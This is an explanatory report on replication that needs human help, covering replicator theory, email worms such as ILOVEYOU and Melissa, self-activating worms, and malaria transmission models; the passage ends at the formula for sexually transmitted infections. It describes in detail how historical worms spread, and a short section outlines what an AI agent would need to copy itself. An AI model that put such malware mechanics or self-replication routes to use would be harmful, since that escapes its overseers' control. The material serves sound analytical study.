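# Replication that depends on human help: email worms, carried infections, memes and AI

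## What replication is and which parts of it can be left to others

Replication is a process in which an existing copy of a thing plays a part in producing new copies. Bacteria replicate by dividing, viruses replicate inside cells, and some computer programs replicate across networks. Biologists developed most of the vocabulary. People who study software, culture and, more recently, artificial intelligence have borrowed it because things in those fields also multiply, and the number of copies also depends on what their surroundings contribute.

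The surroundings often include people. ILOVEYOU, an email worm of 2000, ran on a new computer only when somebody opened the attachment. A chain letter spreads only if its readers copy it. How much of the work can a thing leave to others and still spread? And if it leaves much of the work to them, in what sense does it replicate *itself*?

### Replicators, hosts, helpers and vectors

The term *replicator* comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) applied it to "anything in the universe of which copies are made", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes him. The definition is very loose. Dawkins wanted a word that covered more than genes, and he had already coined *meme* in 1976 for a cultural counterpart whose standing scholars still dispute. On his account, replicators have three basic properties: they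 last, they produce many copies, and the copies are accurate. A replicator lasts as a pattern, even if its material doesn't. A gene, for example, loses half its physical substance each time a cell copies it.

Dawkins also drew two distinctions, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes. An active replicator influences its own chance of being copied, as DNA does when the proteins it codes for affect the organism. DNA that the cell never transcribes has no such influence and is passive. Separately, a replicator is germ-line if it can be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, and dead-end if it can't. Immune cells are dead-end replicators. They multiply vigorously during an infection, and selection improves them as they do, but their line ends when the body dies.

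Because spread depends on active replicators, this report uses *replicator* more narrowly than Dawkins did, to mean a thing that cells, machines or people copy and whose own features affect how many copies they make. An active replicator doesn't have to do anything itself. For example, people photocopy a good recipe more often than a dull memo, so the words on the page affect the number of copies.

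A *host* is the body, computer or mind in which the copying takes place. A *vector* is an organism that carries an infection from one host to another, as a mosquito carries malaria. A *helper* is a person whose action a copy needs to be made, to travel or to start working. A person can be both host and helper, like a reader who believes a chain letter and posts ten more copies. The distinction between helpers and vectors matters because a warning can change what a helper does but not what a mosquito does.

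### Four jobs

Genes replicate only with the help of complicated molecular machinery. Some of Dawkins's critics, including the geneticist Richard Lewontin, took him to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that no biologist has ever believed that. The complaint is still useful because it raises the question of what the DNA contributes and what the cell does.

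Replication consists of four jobs: making the copy, moving it to a place where it can work, starting it there (*activation*), and supplying energy and materials throughout.

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues classify worms by what carries them and, separately, by what activates them. A program can be very good at travelling and still sit unopened in an inbox. *Computer Worm*, a glossary entry from the training company CyberDefenders, limits the word "worm" to programs that do not wait for a user, which would exclude ILOVEYOU. The wider usage, which includes both kinds, is more convenient, with *self-activating* for worms that start without help and *human-activated* for those that a person has to open.

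All replication requires energy. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2013) derived a lower bound on the heat that a self-replicating system must give off. The bound depends on the replicator's growth rate, durability and internal entropy (loosely, its disorder). Sustained copying therefore needs a supply of energy from outside.

Five cases, taken through the four jobs, come out like this:

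| Case | Making the copy | Moving it | Starting it | Energy and materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | The cell's own machinery | Its own swimming, or water, air and other organisms | Nothing further: the new cell is already alive | Nutrients from the surroundings |
| Virus | The machinery of the cell it infects | Air, body fluids, touch or a vector | Entry into a suitable cell | The infected cell |
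| Seedless banana | The plant grows a shoot; a grower cuts it off | The grower | The grower plants it and it takes root | Sun, soil, water and the grower's care |
| Self-activating worm | The infected computer, on the worm's instructions | The network | A flaw in the receiving computer's software | The computers' owners, who pay for hardware and power |
| Photocopied page | The photocopier and the person at the button | Whoever hands it on | A reader | Paper, toner and electricity |

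None of the five can replicate without an environment. The bacterium comes closest, but it starves without nutrients. Despite its reputation for doing everything itself, the worm has no machinery of its own. No person has to act for it to spread, but it relies on the computers it runs on.

The common eating varieties of banana depend on farmers to replicate. They have no viable seed, so growers cut shoots from the base of a plant and set them in new ground. The plant can grow the shoot itself but can't move it to another plantation. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives the similar example of Red Delicious apple trees, which are all clones of one tree that lived in Iowa. Dependence on people has evidently not kept the number of clones low.

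Plants grown from cuttings seem to count as replication, though one could object that they are only growth. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that dandelions which spring from cloned seed are the scattered parts of one large individual. By that reasoning, all Red Delicious trees are parts of a single tree. Godfrey-Smith (2018) replies in *Individuals* that bacteria also divide into near-identical cells, so by the same argument they would not reproduce either. If one strain in a dish outgrew another because it could cope with a toxin, that would not count as natural selection. This reply also justifies counting individual plants in the banana's case.

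### Scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducing things by where their reproductive machinery is. *Simple reproducers*, such as bacterial cells, use their own machinery and take in energy and raw materials. *Collective reproducers*, such as animals, have parts that can themselves reproduce, such as cells. *Scaffolded reproducers* depend on machinery outside themselves. Either a larger unit copies them as it reproduces, as with chromosomes, or a separate entity does, as with viruses.

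Godfrey-Smith draws no sharp boundaries between these categories. Mitochondria, the bodies in our cells that carry out respiration, descend from free-living bacteria and retain remnants of the capacity to reproduce independently. The LessWrong forum post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* lists them, along with memes, among the less typical scaffolded cases.

Scaffolded things can still evolve. Godfrey-Smith proposes testing whether entities vary, pass on traits when they reproduce, and differ in how successfully they reproduce. He would apply the same test to genes, organisms, artifacts and ideas. Genes pass it without any copying machinery of their own. In his picture, once organisms control energy and the machinery of reproduction, they can reproduce other things as well. Scaffolded reproduction, whether of a virus or a chain letter, therefore ultimately depends on an organism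 that does its own copying.

The category of scaffolded reproducers covers only how the copy is made, not the other three jobs. A banana plant grows shoots with its own machinery, so it is not a scaffolded reproducer, but it reaches new plantations only when growers take it there.

### Self-replication as a matter of degree

If every replicator depends on something else, the yes-or-no question of whether a thing replicates itself seems badly posed. Theorists of self-copying automata tried for a long time to save the question by ruling out trivial cases. In one such case, a grid of cells follows the rule that any cell next to an active one becomes active. An active cell then "reproduces" without limit, although the rule does all the copying. Arthur Burks, who compiled John von Neumann's work on the subject, proposed that a genuine self-reproducer must also be a universal computer. Christopher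 Langton pointed out that this requirement excludes every natural self-reproducer as well as the trivial cases.

Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, recount this history and treat self-replication as a quantity instead of trying to draw the line. They consider it a property of the interaction between a thing and its surroundings. Snowshoe hares, for example, replicate well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and worse in deep space.

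Their measure compares two futures. Take a context E that contains the system S, and a context E′ that resembles E as closely as possible except that S is missing. Let both run. At any time t, the *presence* P(t) is the probability that a randomly chosen part of the context matches S to within some tolerance. Total the presence over time in each future, and take the logarithm of the ratio as the time span T grows without limit:

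self-replicability of S in E = lim (T → ∞) log [ ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt in E ÷ ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt in E′ ]

A value of zero means that putting S there made no difference to how much S exists later. A positive value means it led to more, and a negative value means it led to less.

One of their examples is a ring of seven cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The pattern "three neighbouring cells on" turns up 13 times in fourteen steps if the ring starts with it, and 7 times if the ring starts in a nearly identical state without it. The score is log(13/7), about 0.62. In a similar ring of five cells, no pattern scores above zero. Another example is a crystal-like system that grows exponentially once a seed exists. Seeds also form spontaneously, with probability c per unit of time. The score is log(1 − 1/log(1 − c)), which is about 6.9 when c is 0.001 but only 0.13 when c is 0.999, because adding a seed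 changes little if one was going to appear anyway.

Measures of self-replication differ in how they treat human help. One example is a robot made of Molecubes, cubes that swivel and grip one another with magnets. A stack of four can build a second stack from cubes it picks up at a fixed feeding point. A large store could keep that point full, or a person could put down each new cube by hand. Adams and Lipson give the robot the same score in both cases. They contrast this with a measure by Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues, under which a system is "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an external agent controls any part of the process. Adams and Lipson take this to mean that the hand-fed robot is not self-replicating. Published definitions of autonomous replication by AI differ on a similar point.

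Adams and Lipson offer a way to rank dependence, by finding the minimal environment in which each thing reaches a given score. A cell needs energy and raw materials. A virus also needs a cell, so it counts as the more trivial replicator.

Still, a score based only on outcomes leaves out who did the work, which anyone who wants to interrupt the spread needs to know. The score also stops being useful for things that never appear unless somebody puts them there, because the lower total is then zero and the score is infinite. This happens with a set of mechanical self-copying blocks that L. S. Penrose designed to copy only when a pattern was already present. Much the same is true of a particular virus or chain letter, since nobody expects it to arise twice.

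### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists compare such things using a more practical figure, the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case produces, or of new copies that one copy produces. At R = 0.8, 100 copies produce 80 new ones, which produce 64, which produce about 51. The line dies out, and the total, including the first 100, never passes 500. At R = 2, 100 copies produce 200, then 400, then 800, and the tenth generation would number over 100,000 if there were enough hosts.

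R is roughly the product of how often each job gets done, so one human step can decide the outcome. If each running copy of an email worm reaches 50 new inboxes and one recipient in 25 opens it, R is 50 × 0.04 = 2. If only 1.6 per cent of recipients open it, R is 0.8 and the worm dies out, even though its program is the same.

So R, like the hare's ability to replicate, depends on both the thing being copied and its setting, and it falls as new hosts run out. R also doesn't measure speed. An R of 2 means that each copy leads to two more on average, whether that takes an hour or a month.

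### What there is to copy in an AI system

With AI, it is easy to lose track of what is being copied. The *weights* of a trained model are the file of numbers that makes it up. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, and developers of *open-weight* models publish the file for anyone to download. A *prompt* is the text someone gives a model to work from. A *persona* is a character the model plays, which a prompt or saved notes can bring back. An *agent* is a model inside a program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out tasks with many steps.

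Copying a persona does not copy the model that produces it. Someone who posts a persona's prompt on a forum shares perhaps a page of text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Every reader who tries the prompt there gets the character from the same model, and on another company's model the character will probably be somewhat different. Adams and Lipson call for a similar distinction in a biological case. As a baby grows, the amount of its genetic material increases but the number of babies does not, so a count of one must not turn into a count of the other.

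How much an AI agent's replication leaves to others depends on what is copied. A full copy needs the model's weights, the surrounding program, any saved notes, and computers to run them on. A lighter copy needs only the program and the notes, and uses an AI company's model over the internet. The company then does most of the computing, and somebody has to keep paying for the account.

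## Email worms that need someone to open them

An email worm is a program that mails copies of itself to the addresses it finds on each computer where it runs. ILOVEYOU, also known as Love Letter, spread around the world this way within a few hours on 4 May 2000. The worm made and sent the copies itself, but each copy ran only if the recipient double-clicked the attachment or their mail program opened attachments automatically.

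ILOVEYOU therefore needed people for only one of the four jobs of replication, starting the copy. This makes it a good case for studying how much one human step limits a program that can do everything else.

### ILOVEYOU step by step

The email had the subject line ILOVEYOU and one sentence asking the reader to "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me". The attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ".TXT" suggests plain text, but only the last ending determines the file type, and ".vbs" marks a script, a list of instructions for Windows to carry out. The email usually came from an acquaintance, because the worm took its addresses from the previous victim's address book. CERT/CC (2000), a computer-security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that most recipients would recognise the sender.

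Bishop (2000), in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*, traced what the script did once it was running:

1. It saved three copies of itself on the disk, two of them under names that looked like parts of Windows, and changed the computer's settings so that those two would run at every restart.
2. It changed the start page of the Internet Explorer browser to the address of a second program, which stole passwords.
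3. It built a web page with the worm inside, for later use in chat rooms.
4. It opened Microsoft's mail program, Outlook, went through every address list and mailed itself to every address. It recorded each one, so that nobody received two letters from the same computer.
5. It searched every folder on the computer's own drives and on any network drives within reach. It replaced pictures and several kinds of script with copies of itself, and it hid music files behind copies with similar names.
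6. Wherever it found the chat program mIRC, it left instructions to send the web page to other people in the user's chat channels.

ILOVEYOU had no limit on how many contacts it mailed itself to, though Bishop found a programming mistake that made it skip any address list with only one entry. Some accounts of ILOVEYOU mistakenly include a limit of the first 50 contacts, which belonged to Melissa, a year earlier.

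The person only had to double-click. The six steps ran without anyone having to choose recipients, agree to write to them or make any further decision.

They did, however, create more chances for someone to click. A user who went looking for a photograph after step 5 would find a file with almost the same name, and opening it started the worm again. If the file was on a shared drive, as CERT/CC pointed out, the person who opened it might have a computer that was still uninfected. The web page for chat rooms displayed an instruction to press "Yes" to enable ActiveX, a browser feature that would let the page run the script inside it. Even the password stealer needed approval, since the browser would ask whether to save or run it, and its file name made it look like a repair for Windows.

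Restarting the computer also ran the worm again. It then wrote only to addresses that the user had added since the last run.

By 2 p.m. US Eastern time on the first day, CERT/CC had received reports of more than 300,000 affected computers at over 250 sites, according to its first advisory, reproduced in AUSCERT's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000). By late afternoon on 8 May, it had reports of over 500,000 computers at more than 650 sites. These figures include only what organisations chose to report to CERT/CC, but more than half of the four-day total had come in by the first afternoon, so many people must have opened the letter quickly or had mail programs that opened it for them.

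### Relatives, older and newer

The method was already more than twelve years old. In December 1987 a German student wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen of an IBM terminal, then sent it to some friends. According to Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999), the program also looked for the file in which the user kept short names for correspondents, and mailed itself to everyone listed there. *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) describes how the program, which became known as the Christmas Tree EXEC, clogged corporate and university mainframes. Recipients had little reason to suspect it, because it did draw the Christmas tree they expected.

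Melissa (March 1999) was a *macro*, a small program stored inside a document, in this case a Microsoft Word file. The email carrying it had the subject "Important Message From", followed by the sender's real name, and claimed to enclose a document that the recipient had asked for. CERT/CC (1999) found that once somebody opened the document with macros enabled, Melissa mailed it to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book on the computer. This could reach more than 50 people per address book, because an entry could be a mailing list.

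Melissa also made later infections easier. It lowered Word's security setting so that the user would no longer see a warning about macros, and it infected the template Word uses for new documents. Documents the user wrote afterwards could carry the macro. If a colleague opened one, Melissa could mail it onward, using somebody's real and possibly confidential work as bait. CERT/CC received its first reports on a Friday, and by Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes.

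Other worms of the period relied on people's own correspondence. Chen and Robert, in *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms*, describe Happy99, which displayed New Year fireworks when somebody ran it. After that, whenever the user sent an email, the worm sent a copy of itself to the same recipients in a second message. ExploreZip answered incoming mail with a copy of itself, so it appeared to be a reply from someone the recipient had just written to.

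A worm's author also has to choose a lure. Weaver and colleagues found appeals to urgency in Melissa, to vanity in ILOVEYOU and to greed in Benjamin, a worm that posed as free copies of copyrighted material. Lures are easy to change, and people made new versions of ILOVEYOU by rewriting the message while leaving the copying code much the same. When mail filters began to reject the subject line ILOVEYOU, people sent the worm out again disguised as a joke. In another version, the email said that the recipient's credit card had been charged about $300 for a Mother's Day present and that the invoice was attached. Bishop called this "a very successful idea".

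Some recent attacks still need a person to start them. The SORVEPOTEL worm of 2025 spread through WhatsApp, where a message from a friend has much the same advantage as it had in Outlook. "ClickFix" lures get people to run a command themselves. ClickFix is only a way to start a program, and if that program sends nothing to anyone else, it isn't a worm, however many people fall for the lure.

### Four ways to start a worm

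Weaver and colleagues distinguish four kinds of activation. In *human activation*, a person has to run the worm, normally because its author has tricked them. In *human activity-based activation*, the worm runs when a person does something they would have done anyway, such as logging in or restarting the computer. The Nimda worm spread partly by writing itself to shared drives, where an ordinary action like these could later start it. *Scheduled process activation* relies on jobs that a computer runs automatically at set times. Some early automatic updaters, for instance, didn't check where an update came from, so an attacker could get them to install a false one. In *self-activation*, the worm uses a flaw in a program that is always running and reachable over the network, and it starts as soon as it arrives.

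"A Taxonomy of Computer Worms" ranks human activation as the slowest way to start a worm. Some worms start almost at once, while others wait for days or weeks. Most people don't want a worm on their computer, so its author has to deceive them into opening it. Activity-based activation, in which the user's routine actions start the worm, needs no deception, but the worm still has to wait until the person comes back from lunch or switches the machine on in the morning. A worm activated by a scheduled job starts when the job next runs, whatever the user is doing.

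This ranking compares only one step, how quickly a worm starts. A worm that starts instantly may still lose time looking for targets, and sending out more copies may make up for a slow start.

ILOVEYOU used more than one kind of activation. The first double click was human activation. A restart was activity-based activation, and so was a later double click by someone who only wanted to see a photograph. On computers whose mail program ran the script on arrival, nobody had to do anything. BubbleBoy, which appeared around the same time, was built to run without a double click. Chen and Robert report that it used a flaw in Internet Explorer to run when a user previewed the message in Outlook, although it sent copies of itself only after the next restart.

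### The dispute over the word "worm"

Like CyberDefenders, Living Internet's *Internet Worms* defines worms in a way that excludes ILOVEYOU, describing them as "truly autonomous" and as replicating without human assistance. Chen and Robert also define a worm as independent of any human action, but they later call Love Letter a worm, and within one paragraph they call the Christmas program both a "virus" and a "worm". Kienzle and Elder's *Recent Worms* (2003) instead includes programs that spread "with or without human assistance".

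Even single organisations and authors have changed their usage. CERT/CC (1999) wrote in its FAQ on Melissa that the program needed user interaction and that "therefore we do not consider it a worm". A year later, CERT/CC called Love Letter a worm throughout its advisory, although the emailed copies generally needed a user too. Zou, Towsley and Gong wrote about email viruses in *Email Virus Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, but about email worms in a later version of the work, *Email Worm Modeling and Defense*. *Understanding Worms, Their Behaviour and Containing Them*, a university survey, concludes that there is no consensus on what a worm is.

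The term "worm" is confusing partly because people use it to describe both whether a program stands alone, rather than attaching itself to other files as viruses do, and who starts it. Melissa infected Word documents and ILOVEYOU was a complete script, so there was some reason to give them different names, but the reason CERT/CC gave was the user's role. Weaver and colleagues initially separate worms from viruses partly by whether a user has to act, then admit that the line "is not all that sharp". Their taxonomy works better than their definition because it classifies activation separately.

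Bishop uses the word "worm" in his title but gives "discretionary Trojan horse" as the formal term. A Trojan horse is a program that looks like one thing and does another, with the permissions of whoever runs it. Bishop considers a standard protection, under which a computer treats an arriving letter as data and refuses to execute it unless a trusted user takes a specific step. He objects that the recipients were the trusted users and did take that step. Under the computer's rules, they had authorised everything that followed, including the mail to all their friends.

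That is a good reason to keep Bishop's term in mind, but the term describes only how the program got permission to run. "Human-activated worm" also conveys that the program multiplied.

### How many people have to open it

The reproduction number R shows how much the human step matters. For an email worm it is roughly

R = new addresses reached × share of recipients who open the attachment × share of their computers that can run it

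If a worm again reaches 50 new addresses from each computer and every computer is vulnerable, R passes 1 when the opening rate passes 2 per cent. If only half the computers can run the worm, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. If it reaches 500 new addresses from each computer and every computer is vulnerable, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent, or one recipient in 500.

The number of infections can therefore grow even if nearly everybody behaves sensibly. If each infected computer mails the worm to 50 people and 4 per cent of them open the attachment, 48 leave it alone, but infections still double with each generation. The two who open it may be tired, curious or expecting a letter.

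The share of computers that could run the worm depended on what people had bought. ILOVEYOU needed Windows and its scripting software to run in full, and Outlook to send mail. On a Unix computer the attachment was just text. Many Macintoshes would ask the user which program should open the file, and Bishop expected most users to pick one that wouldn't run it. A Macintosh that did run it would lack the Windows settings where the worm recorded its addressees, so the worm could email the same people repeatedly.

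R is an average, and a worm can be unlucky at the start. If each recipient opens the attachment with probability p, and the first victims send out m copies, then the chance that everybody ignores them is (1 − p)^m. For 50 letters, and with every computer vulnerable, the results are:

| Share who open | R | Chance that all 50 recipients ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2% | 1 | 36% |
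| 4% | 2 | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |

The worm can also die out in a later generation. At an opening rate of 4 per cent, a worm that starts from one infected computer has about a 19 per cent chance of dying out at some point, assuming it never runs out of new recipients. The worm's author can make early failure very unlikely by starting with several computers.

The CERT/CC figures for ILOVEYOU don't show how many people opened it, because they count affected computers and not the emails that people deleted. Alex Shipp, who worked at the mail-security company MessageLabs, recalls in eWeek's *When Windows Caught the LoveBug* that users were unaware of such attacks. If so, that is odd, because Melissa had forced some organisations to take their mail systems offline only a year before. Perhaps most users never heard about Melissa, or perhaps people who had learned to distrust Word documents saw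 no danger in a love letter.

### What a simulation adds

The formula treats all users as alike and leaves out time. Zou, Towsley and Gong built a more detailed model in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*. Each user has a probability of opening an infected email and a typical interval between inbox checks, and a worm can travel only between users who are linked as contacts. When a user checks the inbox, the simulation decides separately for each infected email whether the user opens it. If the user does, the worm immediately sends copies to all of that user's contacts. Their standard network had 100,000 users with an average of eight contacts each, ranging from three to 1,833.

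In this model, a user's risk grows with the number of infected emails they receive. A user who opens any one of them with probability C has a chance of 1 − (1 − C)^m of opening at least one out of m. If C is 4 per cent, ten emails raise the chance of infection to about a third. Caution with any one email therefore protects a user less than it appears to, especially a user with many contacts. The calculation assumes that a person decides afresh each time, but somebody who has already deleted love letters from nine colleagues will probably be more suspicious of the tenth.

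How fast an email worm spreads depends on when people check their mail. The researchers ignored the time an email spends in transit because it is tiny compared with the time it waits to be read. They also compared several checking patterns with the same average interval and found that the worm spread faster when the intervals were more irregular. With irregular intervals, some recipients check their mail soon after the worm arrives, and their copies can produce further generations before users with regular habits have opened their first. A few people who check constantly can speed up the spread for everybody, even if others hardly look at their mail.

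How contacts are distributed across a network also affects how fast a worm spreads. The researchers examined over 800,000 Yahoo! mailing groups, which ranged from four members to more than 100,000. They inferred that email contacts are similarly uneven, since a computer that holds the address of a large list can reach everyone on it. In their simulations, a worm spread much faster on an uneven network than on two more even ones with the same average number of contacts. It tended to reach well-connected users early, and they each sent out many infected emails. Once most of these users were infected, most of those remaining had few contacts and were harder to reach.

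An uneven spread of links also helps defenders. When the researchers made the best-connected 5 per cent of users immune, as if those people never opened a suspicious attachment, they removed 55.5 per cent of the links the worm could travel along, and the worm slowed markedly. The same measure had little effect on the two networks with more evenly spread links.

The simulations also show why the word "new" belongs in the formula for R. Infected people tend to know one another, so many of their emails go to computers that already have the worm. The researchers give the example of a grid in which everyone has four contacts and one person infects three of them. The four infected people have ten links to healthy people, whereas they would have 16 if they were scattered around the grid. An equation that ignores the clustering overstates the chances of further spread by 60 per cent at that point.

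All of these results come from simulation. In their standard runs, Zou and colleagues used an average opening probability of 0.5, which they assumed rather than measured. That is 25 times the 2 per cent threshold in the example above, and unsurprisingly the worm took off in all 100 of their test runs. They acknowledge that they could not easily check the model against real outbreaks, because few people had monitored email worms on a large scale and organisations were reluctant to share their mail traffic. The results on habits and networks are therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting how many people a given worm will infect.

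### Worms that don't wait

A self-activating worm has no opening rate. Code Red, which appeared in July 2001, used a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. It tried internet addresses at random, and any vulnerable server that it found became infected and joined the search. Zou and colleagues give the standard equation for worms of this sort:

dI/dt = (η/Ω) × I × (N − I)

Here I is the number of infected computers, N the number that are vulnerable or already infected, η the number of addresses that each copy tries per unit of time, and Ω the number of addresses it chooses from. While I is still small, the number of infections doubles every ln 2 × Ω/(ηN) units of time. This doubling time doesn't depend on people's email habits or curiosity. People affect it mainly through N, because a computer stays vulnerable only until its owner repairs the flaw.

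The first version of Code Red activated itself but still spread slowly. A programming mistake gave every copy the same list of addresses, so the copies kept trying computers that others had already tried. Chen and Robert put its total at 200,000 computers in six days. Melissa, which needed a person to open each document, spread at the same average pace, reaching 100,000 computers in about three days. ILOVEYOU was faster than either, with over 300,000 computers reported on its first afternoon. Investigators counted these outbreaks in different ways, but the differences in speed are large enough to show that worms that need human activation aren't always slower.

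A second version soon fixed the mistake by having each copy produce its own random list. It infected more than 359,000 computers within 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. According to the equation, that total and peak rate imply that infections doubled about every half hour at first.

In January 2003, Slammer removed another delay. Code Red had to wait for a response from each address before it could use that connection for another. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data that needed no reply, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Weaver and colleagues estimate that with this method Code Red could have infected nearly all its potential victims in less than 15 minutes, instead of roughly 12 hours. An email worm can't be sped up comparably, because sending the emails sooner doesn't make recipients read them.

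An email worm that relies on someone opening it doesn't need a software flaw. Zou and colleagues list this as one reason email appeals to attackers, along with the facts that almost every computer user has it and that people trust mail from friends. Code Red could no longer infect a web server once the owner had installed Microsoft's patch, but no patch could remove a person's willingness to open an email, and an attacker could always write a different email.

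Some worms spread both by email and by scanning for vulnerable computers. Nimda did both, and also wrote itself to shared drives. A firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from outside, may keep a scanning worm out of a company's network, but the email gets through. If one employee opens it, the worm is inside the firewall and can scan the rest of the network without further help.

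## Infections that travel by mosquito bite or by sex

A malaria parasite can't get from one person to another by itself. A mosquito has to bite somebody who is infected, survive while the parasites mature inside it, and then bite somebody else. Gonorrhoea spreads mainly when people have sex. In both diseases, the microbe multiplies inside its hosts, and the behaviour of mosquitoes or people spreads it.

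The ILOVEYOU worm needed one action from each new victim, while malaria needs two bites from the same mosquito, often more than a week apart. Many mosquitoes die before the second bite, but malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, mainly children under five (Dahlin, Robert and Childs, 2025, *Once bitten, twice shy*).

### From person to mosquito and back

Ronald Ross, who held a military post in India, showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria parasites. He published his first mathematical model of the process in 1908, and George Macdonald developed the theory further in the 1950s. Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, found that there is no single "Ross-Macdonald model", only a family of models with much the same assumptions. They all follow the parasite through four steps:

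1. An infected mosquito passes parasites to a person while it feeds.
2. The parasites multiply in the person until the blood near the skin holds enough of them to infect another mosquito.
3. An uninfected mosquito swallows parasites with the person's blood.
4. The parasites develop inside the mosquito until they reach its salivary glands or mouthparts, ready for the next bite.

*Reaction-Diffusion Systems in Epidemiology* (2017) describes the fourth step as including another phase of reproduction, so a mosquito is a host for malaria as well as a vector.

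The bite also has stages, which Dahlin and colleagues list as finding a person, landing, probing the skin for a blood vessel, and drinking. Parasites usually enter the person during probing, when the mosquito releases saliva, and enter the mosquito when it drinks. A slap before probing prevents infection in either direction, but a later one may come too late to protect the person and may send a hungry mosquito on to bite somebody else.

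### Counting the bites

The reproduction number for malaria multiplies these steps together. In a population where nobody else has the infection yet, epidemiologists write it as R₀:

R₀ = m a² b c e^(−μn) ÷ (r μ)

- m is the number of mosquitoes per person. Only adult females count, because only they drink blood.
- a is the number of times a day that one mosquito bites a person.
- b is the probability that a bite from an infectious mosquito infects the person.
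- c is the probability that a mosquito becomes infected when it bites an infected person.
- μ is the mosquito's death rate per day, so a mosquito can expect to live another 1/μ days.
- n is the number of days the parasites need inside the mosquito before a bite can pass them on.
- r is the rate per day at which people recover, so an infection lasts 1/r days on average.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and e^(−μn) is the share of infected mosquitoes that survive those n days.

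Suppose there are ten mosquitoes per person (m = 10), and each bites a person about once every three days (a = 0.3). Half of the bites that could pass on the infection do so, in either direction (b = c = 0.5). Mosquitoes live ten more days on average (μ = 0.1), the parasites need ten days to mature (n = 10), and a person stays infectious for 100 days (r = 0.01). Then

R₀ = 10 × 0.3² × 0.5 × 0.5 × e^(−1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 83

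Following one infected person gives the same result. Ten mosquitoes that each bite 0.3 times a day make three bites a day, or 300 over the whole infection. Half of those bites infect the mosquito, which makes 150 infected mosquitoes. About 37 per cent of these, or 55, survive the ten days until they can infect anyone. Each survivor then lives another ten days on average and bites three more times. Half of these roughly 166 bites cause a new infection, for a total of about 83.

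If the mosquitoes' death rate doubles to μ = 0.2 and nothing else changes, the person still infects 150 mosquitoes, but only 20 of them live long enough to become infectious. Those 20 then average only one and a half bites each before they die, so R₀ falls from 83 to about 15.

If the number of mosquitoes had halved instead, R₀ would have fallen only to about 41. Macdonald used this kind of comparison in the 1950s to argue for killing adult mosquitoes by spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on killing larvae, which reduces the number of mosquitoes, the factor to which he ascribed "the least influence". In practice, a higher death rate also reduces numbers. Smith and colleagues note that if mosquitoes hatch at the same rate but live half as long, there will be half as many. In the example, the two effects together would bring R₀ down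 to about 7.6.

Larval control can still work if it goes far enough. Ross showed with his early models that a campaign doesn't have to kill every mosquito, because the infection dies out once the number of mosquitoes per person falls below a threshold. With the original figures above, that threshold is about one mosquito for every eight people.

### Why the biting rate counts twice

The biting rate a is squared in the formula because a mosquito must bite one person to pick up the parasites and another to deliver them. Doubling the number of mosquitoes doubles the number that become infected, but each infected mosquito still delivers the same number of bites. Doubling the biting rate doubles both the number of infected mosquitoes and the number of bites each one delivers, so R₀ rises fourfold.

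The same arithmetic applies when mosquitoes feed on other animals. If mosquitoes that fed only on people start taking half their meals from cattle, the rate at which each one bites people (a) halves, and R₀ falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The biting rate is also one of the harder quantities to measure. Modellers usually assume that a mosquito takes one blood meal per egg-production cycle, so they estimate the biting rate from the cycle's length. Dahlin and colleagues object that mosquitoes commonly bite more than once per cycle, especially when their victims interrupt them. Interruptions also make the cycle longer. If a mosquito bites twice as many times per cycle but the cycle takes twice as long, its biting rate stays the same.

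Published values of R₀ for malaria can also differ because some papers, including *Digital Twin Models for Malaria Transmission* (2026), use the square root of the classical quantity, which would turn 83 into about 9. Qu and Ashwath (2026), in *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R₀ Across Compartmental Disease Models*, explain this version as an average over the two halves of the cycle. In the example, one person gives rise to 55 infectious mosquitoes and each of those infects 1.5 people, and the geometric mean of 55 and 1.5 is about 9. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but a reader comparing two papers has to check which version each one uses.

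### How high it gets in practice

An R₀ of 83 is far higher than that of the email worm in the earlier example, which doubled with each generation, but it would be unremarkable for malaria in Africa. In *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria and Its Implications*, Smith, McKenzie and colleagues (2007) estimated R₀ for 121 African populations from the number of infectious bites a person receives in a year and the share of people who carry the parasite, both of which field researchers often record. The estimates ranged from around 1 to more than 3,000, with a median of 115.

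These numbers depend heavily on the model used to calculate them and don't come from counts of new cases. For an area of Papua New Guinea with about 150 infectious bites per person per year, the same method would give an R₀ above 500. Other researchers had estimated it at about 7, using the antibodies found in people of different ages. Smith and colleagues could not explain why the two methods disagreed so much.

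In a small population, R₀ is better read as a measure of how much transmission a control programme would have to remove than as a count of new cases. An R₀ of 3,000 can't mean 3,000 new cases in a village of 300, where many of the infectious bites land on people who already have malaria.

### Partners instead of mosquitoes

A sexually transmitted infection needs no vector, and its basic formula is shorter:

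R₀ = β c D

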